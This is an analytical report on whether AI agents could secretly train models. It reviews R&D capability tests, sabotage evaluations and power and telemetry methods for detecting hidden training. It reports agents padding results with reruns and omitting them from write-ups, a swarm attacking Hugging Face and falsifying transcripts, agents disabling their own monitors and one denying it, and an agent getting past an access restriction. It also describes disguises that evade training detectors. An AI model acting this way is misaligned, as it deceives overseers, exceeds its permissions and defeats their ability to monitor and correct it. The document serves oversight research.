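*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the results of a test of invention by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 chip-hours and a strong existing method, without internet access, and asked them to develop a new technique that improved on it. Epoch then compared their gains with those from SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

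On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal running times the part that counted under the rules achieved 15 per cent. Even that 15 per cent seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol could see. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, apparently included the SDPO paper. Astra got the best result of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text. Getting a delicate method to work therefore takes skill as well as the idea, which is a reason to be less optimistic than the speedruns alone would justify.

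Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents can invent when they have no numerical target. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data no longer resembles a model's training data. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

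The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of chip-hours. This surprised the team, because nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration and chose an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments that couldn't have settled the matter. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on.

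They also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. According to R&D World, when the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, Sol spent all the money in just over two days and couldn't use the roughly 100 hours it had left.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the work and had their own answers to the same questions. But the agents' AI reviewers had raised many of the same complaints, so bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. Newer models haven't obviously solved the problem. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, on tasks from Epoch's own work, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

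IFP, an American think tank, gives a more favourable example. On an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But a program could score the attempts, so the task was closer to improving a recipe than to open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. If it is mostly the latter, agents are closer to doing the whole job than their rejected papers suggest.

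### Agents that overstate their results

In Epoch's test, both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept whichever scored best by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed methods as new.

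Sol's omission is directly relevant to covert training because the agent ran training jobs and left them out of its report. The test's rules allowed the jobs and Epoch could read the logs, so this falls well short of hiding a forbidden run. Owen and Bye don't know how far the agents meant to deceive anyone. But an operator who relied on agents' reports to know what had trained on its chips would have been misinformed, even if the agents weren't plotting against it.

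How often agents cheat depends heavily on the test. In *PostTrainBench*, some agents trained on the test questions, submitted a finished model they had downloaded, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these were reruns in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Prime Intellect designed its rules around tricks that earlier models had used, and it stopped its hourly checks after hundreds of them found no cheating.

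A plausible explanation is that agents exaggerate when a higher number counts as success and results are loosely checked. If so, an operator could manage the problem by checking results independently. The same habit would hinder an agent training in secret, because it has to judge its own work and could easily mistake a lucky run for a better model.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, and frontier models are far larger. The best evidence that the skill carries over to larger models is again from Chen and colleagues, whose agents found methods on small models that still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When given a week per model, the agents also reduced all ten failures together in models of 32 and 72 billion weights.

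In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only some of Anthropic's training for good behaviour. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on a behavioural test, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full process. So an agent can do useful fine-tuning on a frontier model with very little data, at least when the company supplies the weights, the chips and a working training system.

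An agent has much less room for trial and error when it builds a large model from scratch. An agent that tunes a small model can make 150 attempts because each takes half an hour. A run that occupies thousands of chips for months can hardly be repeated, so the agent would have to predict from small experiments what will work at full size. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the tricks from its speedrun would carry over to real training. Larger-scale tests are still in preparation. OpenRSI, a project with partners at several American universities, published a preview in September 2026 with sample tasks that need 5,815 to 20,864 H100-hours per run.

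### What the tests leave out

In every one of these tests, the agent had permission to train, a suitable machine and no reason to hide. An agent deceiving an honest operator would have none of these advantages. Tests of hidden side tasks, which the next section covers, come closer to its situation, but they rarely involve a full training job. The amounts of chip time also differ widely from what such an agent could divert:

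| Test | Work | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| *PostTrainBench* | Tuning a small model for one test | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Searching for a method against one failure | About 75 |
| Prime Intellect | Fable 5's best speedrun attempt | Up to 1,670 |
| Owen and Bye | Inventing a training technique | 3,000 |
| OpenRSI | Planned large-scale tasks | 5,815 to 20,864 |

Only the first two fit within 100 chip-hours. Fable 5 closed about 41 per cent of the speedrun gap in its first day, with up to 192 chip-hours.

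Secrecy would also make mistakes riskier. When Opus 4.5 wasted nearly six hours on its first run in *PostTrainBench*, it lost only time. An agent working in secret would also have had to explain why a chip was busy. It would have to find errors, repeat experiments and test the finished model while doing its assigned work well enough to avoid questions. The poor sense of time and money that Kirgis and colleagues observed would be a serious handicap.

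In other respects, the tests may understate what agents could do. *PostTrainBench* requires an agent to start from an untuned model and forbids it to submit one that others have already tuned. A covert trainer could start from a good open-weight model that its developers had already tuned, and change only the behaviour it wanted to alter. An agent inside an AI company might also find working training code already in place. The most capable agents are usually newer than those in published studies.

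A cheating operator avoids most of these difficulties. It can give agents permission, machines and as many attempts as its hidden chips allow. It can also have people choose the research direction and check the results. Judging by Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, agents could then do most of the engineering. The operator would still need a few experienced researchers who knew about the project.

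## Have agents misused computers, and do tests catch hidden work?

An agent that can train a model won't necessarily do so without permission. Two kinds of evidence bear on whether it would. Agents have already used computers in unauthorised ways, and researchers have tested whether a monitor notices when they order an agent to do something in secret.

### Mining cryptocurrency on training chips

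The known case that most resembles covert training involves an agent called ROME. A team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training it with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, reports that the agent diverted some of the team's AI chips from training to mine cryptocurrency, and that it opened an unauthorised connection from a cloud machine to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

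The team found out when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining and some like attempts to reach internal networks. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's logs. The traffic occurred while the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that led to it.

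*Let It Flow* calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. That explains little, because an action is instrumental if it helps to achieve some goal, and it's hard to see how mining would help anyone fix a bug. The paper doesn't give the amount of computing diverted or quote the agent's reasoning. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to questions for Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Another possible explanation is that the agent installed an infected software package that mined for somebody else, although the paper presents the mining as the agent's own doing.

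Cryptocurrency mining and covert training both take AI chips away from approved work. But a miner has to exchange data with the currency's network to earn anything, and ROME's team noticed that traffic before it noticed how the chips were being used. A fine-tuning job that reads local data and saves its checkpoint to a local disk might send no data out, so the same firewall could easily have missed it.

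### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident so far took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing a research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, the library of open models.

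Most of the agents were trying to pass an exercise that they couldn't solve in the required way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible. The agents worked out how to produce the right answers within hours, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't check for cheating, so they could have just submitted their answers.

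OpenAI took more than a week to notice that its agents had breached Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the start of the main activity to 8 July and its peak to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

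OpenAI had an earlier warning on 4 July, when heavy use by agents caused an outage in an internal system that some of them were already using to leave each other messages. OpenAI investigated, paused a number of evaluations and replaced the system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following evening a new group of agents was communicating in much the same way.

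### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic reported two incidents in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and "motivated reasoning". The model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet. Both companies paused some of their training after these incidents.

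OpenAI has also acknowledged that its agents used wiki sites as improvised message boards. CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* describes how a swarm of them took over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to cheat during tests. Reuters made this public before OpenAI acknowledged it.

One incident happened during a training task that OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that was attempting the nanoGPT speedrun. The model found a better way of lowering the learning rate during training. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access and published the idea on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. This was consistent with the speedrun's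 own rules, which tell entrants to publish there. OpenAI withdrew the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

OpenAI paused the model's internal use because of this and similar behaviour, then replayed some of the earlier tasks with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour but missed some that OpenAI judged minor. In one missed case, a machine the model had been using disappeared, and the model searched through others. It got into several of its own user's machines and tried but failed to get into some belonging to other employees. OpenAI could see no good reason for this. The machines had ordinary processors, not AI chips, so the model couldn't have trained much on them. But an agent that wanted to train in secret would also have to start by looking for unmonitored computers.

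*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) details two further cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, both during routine programming. In the first, a researcher told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to post anything in Slack while it searched there for employee feedback. The agent later treated this as a reason to switch off security alerts about its own work. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. In the second, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying software from a reference version that had no monitor, and it left the monitor out of the copy. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

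ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the first case happened on 3 October and that OpenAI discovered the second on 6 October. OpenAI didn't give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and no automatic system stopped either run. Zorz also reports that OpenAI had seen several cases in which an agent launched a new workload with monitoring switched off, so the monitor still covered the agent but not the new workload.

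None of these incidents involved an agent training a model without permission, and there seems to be no public report of such a case. The unmonitored workloads are probably the most relevant, because a training job is also a workload that an agent launches and leaves to run. An operator who reads everything an agent writes could still miss what happens in a job the agent started, if the job itself isn't monitored.

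### What the agents were after

The Hugging Face attack provides the most evidence on motive, because OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' unedited reasoning. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
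| A solution to the exercise, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling agents had to pick one main motive, they chose understanding the scorer in about 60 per cent of cases and finding solutions or earlier attempts in about 30 per cent. OpenAI likewise describes the attack in its technical report as a by-product of the models' efforts to solve the evaluations. Redwood Research, quoted by Nolan, calls it score-seeking misalignment, as opposed to a longer-term scheme.

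The agents knew they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. These doubts occasionally stopped them from acting. One agent refused to take part, and another persuaded a third not to email a researcher under false pretences. But most agents that objected carried on anyway. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

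The agents also put a lot of effort into hiding what they did, nearly always from the scorer. At least a fifth of them showed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain falsified entries. Those the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents often discussed how to avoid automatic security checks, but seldom discussed deceiving people. In the worst examples, agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious code they had submitted to Hugging Face.

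No agent reported the attack to a human. Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered reporting some kind of misconduct, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. An operator therefore can't assume that one agent will report another's secret training run, at least if the agents have no clear way to report it.

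All of these findings call for some caution, because the investigators couldn't read transcripts that ran to millions of words and relied on AI assistants instead. The assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues think the summaries may have been too charitable about deception, and they can't rule out that the assistants lied. The investigators also didn't have time to check the motive labels in detail.

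The October cases fit the pattern less well. OpenAI suggests that they could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent follows an instruction further than anybody intended. That would explain why an agent copied a program too faithfully, but not the false denial. The agent had passed the work to a second agent, so it may have reported carelessly on work it hadn't done itself. But it had also considered whether to keep the monitor, so ignorance doesn't convincingly explain the denial. OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation yet, and it plans to test whether its models merely fail to see why monitoring matters or tend to evade it.

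### Tests that order an agent to misbehave

Incidents become known only when somebody notices them, so they can't show how often agents do hidden work undetected. Sabotage evaluations try to measure this directly. Researchers give an agent an ordinary task and a secret one, such as organizing a company's files while also sending one to an outsider. A monitor, usually another language model, then reads a record of what the agent did and rates how suspicious it looks. The agent succeeds if it completes both tasks and the monitor's rating stays low.

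The best-known test of this kind is *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The most successful agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed both tasks without being caught 27 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 15 per cent of the time. The agents relied heavily on a private scratchpad where they could plan without the monitor seeing. They failed mostly because they lost track of the long, complicated work, not because of the monitor.

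Kutasov, Sun and colleagues also compared different models as monitors. The best one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one record of honest work and one of sabotage, it would rate the sabotage as more suspicious 87 per cent of the time. That is a respectable score, but at a company whose agents complete thousands of jobs a day, nearly all of them honest, a monitor sensitive enough to catch most sabotage would also raise a great many false alarms.

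*CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (Ward, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to machine-learning work. It uses the Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, so the agent's ordinary task is to train an accurate model. Its secret task might be to give that model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) or to make it fail on new data. In other versions, the agent has to underperform deliberately to hit a target score. Agents made real progress on the sabotage and could steer their scores towards the targets. Monitors were good at spotting sabotaged code but worse at spotting deliberate underperformance. Combining several monitors' results improved detection, but Ward and colleagues still doubt that monitoring is reliable enough where the stakes are high.

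The difference between the two kinds of sabotage makes sense, because a backdoor has to appear somewhere in the code, while a mediocre model looks the same whether or not the agent made it mediocre on purpose. A separate training job is more like a backdoor. It needs a script, data, an output file and hours of chip time, so a monitor that sees the whole record has several chances to notice it. *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* also allows the agent to train, which makes a suspicious training script harder to pick out than it would be under an inference-only rule, where any training script would be suspicious.

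These figures from 2025 are out of date, mainly because agents no longer lose track of long tasks so easily. The newest results, for GPT-6 Astra, are mixed. OpenAI used the lessons of the Hugging Face attack to build a test in which a model gets a difficult or impossible task and is able to go beyond the permitted targets. *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model from September 2026, reports that without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond those targets in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

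But Astra is also harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, or safety document, as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge Astra from its written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card on the forum LessWrong, says the model can avoid incriminating itself in that reasoning and can evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The commentary calls it "exactly the scary combination" when a model misbehaves less often but gets better at hiding it.

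That seems right, because the two results depend on each other. The case for trusting Astra rests on tests in which it behaved well, and reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to check that it isn't behaving well just because it has recognised a test. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model reasons about how it is being graded or monitored and acts on this in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI measures this using the reasoning the model writes down, so the measure becomes less informative as that reasoning reveals less. There is no evidence that gaming explains Astra's perfect score. Still, Astra was the model running the agent that removed its monitor in October, only weeks after the launch, and denied having done so. A model can respect the boundaries in a test designed around one kind of failure and still fail in a different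 way.

### From these cases to covert training

The strongest reason for reassurance is that training a model seldom helps an agent with its current task. Nearly all the agents in these incidents were trying to finish tasks that people had given them. Forlini reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the hardest 22 per cent of ExploitGym, so agents with manageable tasks mostly made little use of it. A covertly trained model may also be of no use until long after the agent's task has ended, in which case an agent that only wants a good score on that task gains nothing from training it.

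The agents in the attack weren't discreet, either. They filled a shared system with more than a million entries and attacked a well-known company that was bound to investigate, so they presumably had no careful plan to escape notice.

The sabotage evaluations do little to weaken this case. Researchers tell the agent to misbehave in those tests, so the success rates, including the 27 per cent in *SHADE-Arena*, show how often an agent can hide secret work when it tries. They don't measure how likely a deployed agent is to try.

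But an agent can break a ban on training without any long-term plan. In the earlier example of an agent with a million customer messages to sort, the approved model might be too slow to finish by the end of the day. The agent could respect the rule and report that it can't meet the deadline, but one as persistent as those in the Hugging Face attack might look for a way to fine-tune a small model despite the ban.

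The same motive could also lead the agent to hide the training run. The agents in the attack concealed their cheating because they expected the scorer to punish it, and they put far more effort into hiding it than into finding the answers. An agent that knows training is forbidden, and that something checks the logs for it, would be in a very similar position. It could end up deceiving its operator just to get credit for sorting the messages.

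A group of agents can also pursue a goal for longer than any one of them. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with a much larger budget, which then coordinated hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to that successor. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. So although each agent had a short-term task, the group was running something like a research programme. Two thirds of the agents in the sample of 100 were interested in getting generally useful resources. None of the projects that Wijk and colleagues describe involved training a model, but in a few days, without anybody asking them to, the agents built the kind of organisation that a longer training project would need.

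An agent also doesn't always need a motive of its own. A quarter of the sampled agents joined partly because another agent had assigned them work, and OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations. In both October cases, one agent assigned a second to weaken the monitoring. If an agent wrongly concludes that a training run is acceptable, the agents working under it may simply treat the run as an instruction.

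The slow detection is also worrying, because OpenAI's monitoring raised its alert 11 days after the main activity began. Eight chips would take only half a day to use 100 chip-hours, which is about the most an agent could divert within an ordinary task. OpenAI has since introduced tools designed to alert its staff within 30 minutes, but in October two agents still weakened their own monitoring, and no automatic system stopped them. Some of the investigators doubt that better security will be enough. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that focusing only on securing the test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months.

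The lack of any known case of covert training is also weaker evidence than it looks. ROME's team discovered the mining through its network traffic, and OpenAI discovered the attack after the victim had made it public. A small fine-tuning run has no victim and may produce no outside traffic, so it might well go unreported. AI companies are also not currently restricted to inference, so an agent that fine-tuned a small model would often be doing its job, and nobody would have reason to record it as an incident.

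The evidence suggests that the most plausible breach by a deceiving agent is a small training run that helps with an assigned task, which the agent leaves out of its report or disguises to pass an automatic check. There is much less evidence that today's agents would secretly train a successor or pursue any other goal that outlasts their work. ROME is the exception, because its mining served no assigned task, and nobody has properly explained why it happened.

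Agents in sabotage evaluations act under orders. This is the usual objection to such evaluations, but it doesn't apply when the operator is cheating, because the agent would then be acting under orders too. The success rates are therefore a rough guide to how well the agent could do forbidden work and make the record look innocent. The detection rates apply less directly, because the monitor in *SHADE-Arena* reads the agent's real record, whereas a verifier might get only the records that the operator chooses to hand over.

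## Would power and chip readings show that training is under way?

An agent can leave a training run out of its report, but the run still uses electricity, heats the chip and fills its memory. Several researchers have tested whether measuring these effects can distinguish training from inference without anyone looking at the model, the data or the customers' conversations. It usually can on single chips in a laboratory, but it is harder across a whole datacentre, mainly because of false alarms.

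### What training does to the power supply

The forward and backward passes of training are mostly large matrix multiplications, which keep a chip's arithmetic circuits busy and draw a lot of power. The weight update needs little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and rewrite every trainable weight, so the circuits probably spend much of that time waiting for memory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the update on an H200 as a brief, deep dip in power. Inference doesn't produce this dip because it doesn't update weights.

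But part of inference produces a pattern that resembles training. A model processes all the tokens in a prompt together, much as it does in the forward pass of a training step. The power draw looks different once the model starts generating its answer one token at a time, when memory is the bottleneck.

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause together about once a second to exchange gradients. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model each pause as a drop of about 30 per cent in power, regular enough to show up at the building's electricity meter. Machines that serve customers have no shared rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

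Total energy use is a weaker clue than these patterns because a power meter doesn't show how many tokens a chip has processed. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that energy is a fundamental constraint on anyone hiding a training run, since training takes three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. Their argument holds only when comparing the same number of tokens.

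In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that energy per operation on the A100, an older Nvidia chip, varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format and partly with the numbers themselves. They then built pairs of runs that used the same total energy, in which one run did only the declared work and the other also did hidden work equal to as much as 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. Their calculated worst case is 116 per cent, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. That figure assumes that hidden operations use as little energy as multiplying zeros, which would train nothing. They lowered the limit to 5.9 per cent, but only with several further checks and assumptions, including trustworthy knowledge of the chip's clock speed, which no inspector can currently get.

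### Readings from the chip's own sensors

Nvidia's chips already report readings about themselves, called telemetry, and collecting them doesn't slow the chip down. Rahman (who works at the institute behind the draft treaty) and Tajdari used nine of these readings, taken once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

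In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 set-ups that involved no training did about as much arithmetic per byte of memory traffic as training does, so a simple rule such as "heavy arithmetic means training" would have failed. Rahman and Tajdari therefore used a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, and gave it data on how the readings changed over windows of 5 to 60 seconds.

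With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others. The paper also reports 100 per cent accuracy on new, undisguised runs. That is hard to reconcile with the false-positive rate, because the inference and other work it wrongly flagged were also undisguised. Perhaps the higher figure counts whole runs instead of windows.

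About half of the training runs were disguised. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on the results. The disguises varied how busy the chip was, reduced memory use, imitated other programs, mixed training with inference, or spread the work over several chips. In the last round, the evader could also study the previous classifier's inner workings.

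A classifier that had never seen a disguise missed some of them completely. Once it had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. The more useful test is how it did on a kind of disguise left out of its training data:

| Disguises new to the classifier | Average detection |
|---|---|
| All kinds except those designed with knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% |
| All 20 kinds | 92.2% |
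| The four kinds spread over several chips | 99.6% or more |
| The hardest kind, a diluted form of LoRA | 42.6% |

Diluted LoRA mixes small amounts of LoRA training into a lot of inference. The 42.6 per cent detection rate comes from only three variants, all designed with knowledge of the classifier, so it is a rough estimate for a bad case rather than a typical one.

The study's biggest gap is that it didn't test servers handling requests from many users at once, which is most of what an inference-only datacentre would do. The results also depend on accurate readings, and an operator with full control of a machine could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say preventing this would require tamper-resistant hardware. Measuring power at the wall socket might still expose some disguises. When the researchers did this on one desktop computer, some disguises put such a load on the ordinary processor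 that the rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for normal work.

### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can measure a chip's power supply from outside instead of relying on the chip's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single H200 and sampled it 10 million times a second in five-second recordings. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it hadn't seen before.

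Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings of four types of disguised training: splitting up the weight update, slowing the work down, diluting training with inference, and diluting LoRA training with inference. When they left one disguise out of the classifier's training data and then tested the classifier on that disguise, it caught at least 99 per cent of the recordings for three of the four types. For diluted LoRA, it caught 48 to 88 per cent.

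The weight update in diluted LoRA took up only about 1 per cent of a recording, so it barely changed measurements that covered the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the dip, and detection rose to at least 98 per cent. This is encouraging, but they designed the rule after seeing the disguise it catches. They also tuned it to add no false alarms on their own recordings, so it might add some on others.

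The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. That would be a serious delay for a company training a large model over several months.

Someone has to install the probe next to the chip and protect it from tampering. The study tested only one chip, and its examples of inference covered only processing prompts, although a server spends much of its time generating answers.

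### Tests that trust neither the chip nor its host

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that the operator may have tampered with both the chip and the computer around it. Their method sends puzzles to the chip and times the answers. If other work is occupying the circuits that a puzzle needs, the answer comes late. Different puzzles use different parts of the chip, including the units that do most of the matrix multiplication in AI models.

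They also developed a memory test. The verifier fills much of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, requests a calculation that uses it. An operator who had moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model would have to fetch it back. In a test with 60 gigabytes of data on an H100, fetching it back added more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to notice. The test exposed a model with 72 billion weights, which was too large to share the chip's memory with the data.

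These methods show how busy a chip is or how full its memory is, but not whether it is training. In the experiments, the models that competed with the puzzles were doing inference. Monfared and colleagues report no false-positive or false-negative rates. Under an inference-only regime, most chips are supposed to be busy, so a late answer would prove little. The method seems more useful for chips that an operator has declared idle, where any heavy work would be suspicious. Running puzzles continuously also slows the chip's legitimate work, although an occasional memory test barely slows it.

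### Why an accurate classifier can still give mostly false alarms

Suppose a verifier watches 10,000 chips for five minutes, using Rahman and Tajdari's classifier and windows of 30 seconds. That makes 100,000 windows. One chip is training the whole time, so 10 windows contain training and 99,990 don't. The classifier will probably catch all 10, or nearly all. It will also flag 3.06 per cent of the rest:

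99,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,060 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 300 would be real, and a full day would produce about 880,000 false ones. The classifier is no worse than it was in the study, but hardly any runs would be training under a ban, compared with 62 per cent in the study.

The classifier gives a probability that a window contains training, and the verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability before raising an alarm. But a higher threshold also misses more training, starting with disguised runs, because they look most like inference. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would instead want a sensitive setting that catches every run, even if it produces more false positives. That may be reasonable for a few dozen chips, but a regulator monitoring 10,000 would need a way to check each alarm with very little effort.

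Repeated readings help more if their errors are independent. A verifier could divide each chip's windows into groups of five and raise an alarm only when at least three windows in a group look like training. If each window without training has an independent 3.06 per cent chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of three or more false flags in a group is about 0.027 per cent. Across the 20,000 groups in the five minutes, that would produce about five false alarms. The chip that is training would almost certainly set off an alarm in both of its groups.

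But errors often aren't independent. A chip that does the same unusual but permitted work all day will look the same in every window. In the extreme case, all the false flags come from about 306 chips whose work always resembles training:

| Alarm rule | False alarms in five minutes | True alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged window | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Three of five windows, independent errors | About 5 | 2 |
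| Three of five windows, errors always on the same chips | About 612 | 2 |

In that last case, watching for longer doesn't help. The same 306 chips would still be setting off alarms the next day.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The version trained on examples of disguised training detected all three runs in which training shared a chip with inference, but it also flagged 100 per cent of the windows in which a model was only reading prompts. The version trained without those examples flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows, but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely.

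This is surprising, because prompt reading was the only kind of inference in Gargiulo and Kulp's data. Kimpson used a much smaller model and a slower sampling rate, which may explain part of the difference. Still, some companies set aside groups of servers just for reading prompts, and a classifier with this fault would constantly flag those servers.

The verifier could keep a list of harmless patterns and ignore them. Kimpson and colleagues suggest something similar for the regular signals from a datacentre's own equipment, but point out that an operator who knows the list could make its training match a listed pattern.

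Misses can be correlated too. If the classifier flagged a random 42.6 per cent of the windows in a diluted LoRA run, the three-of-five rule would almost certainly catch the run within an hour. But if it misses windows because of something that stays the same throughout the run, monitoring for an hour may be no more likely to catch the run than monitoring for a minute.

### Flagging everything that isn't on the list

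In Kimpson's own method, the verifier first records the chip doing its permitted work, then flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't need to know what training looks like. In the test, the method checked five-second windows, one starting every second, and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked different. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, including some that lasted only about five seconds. The median delay before an alarm was three seconds.

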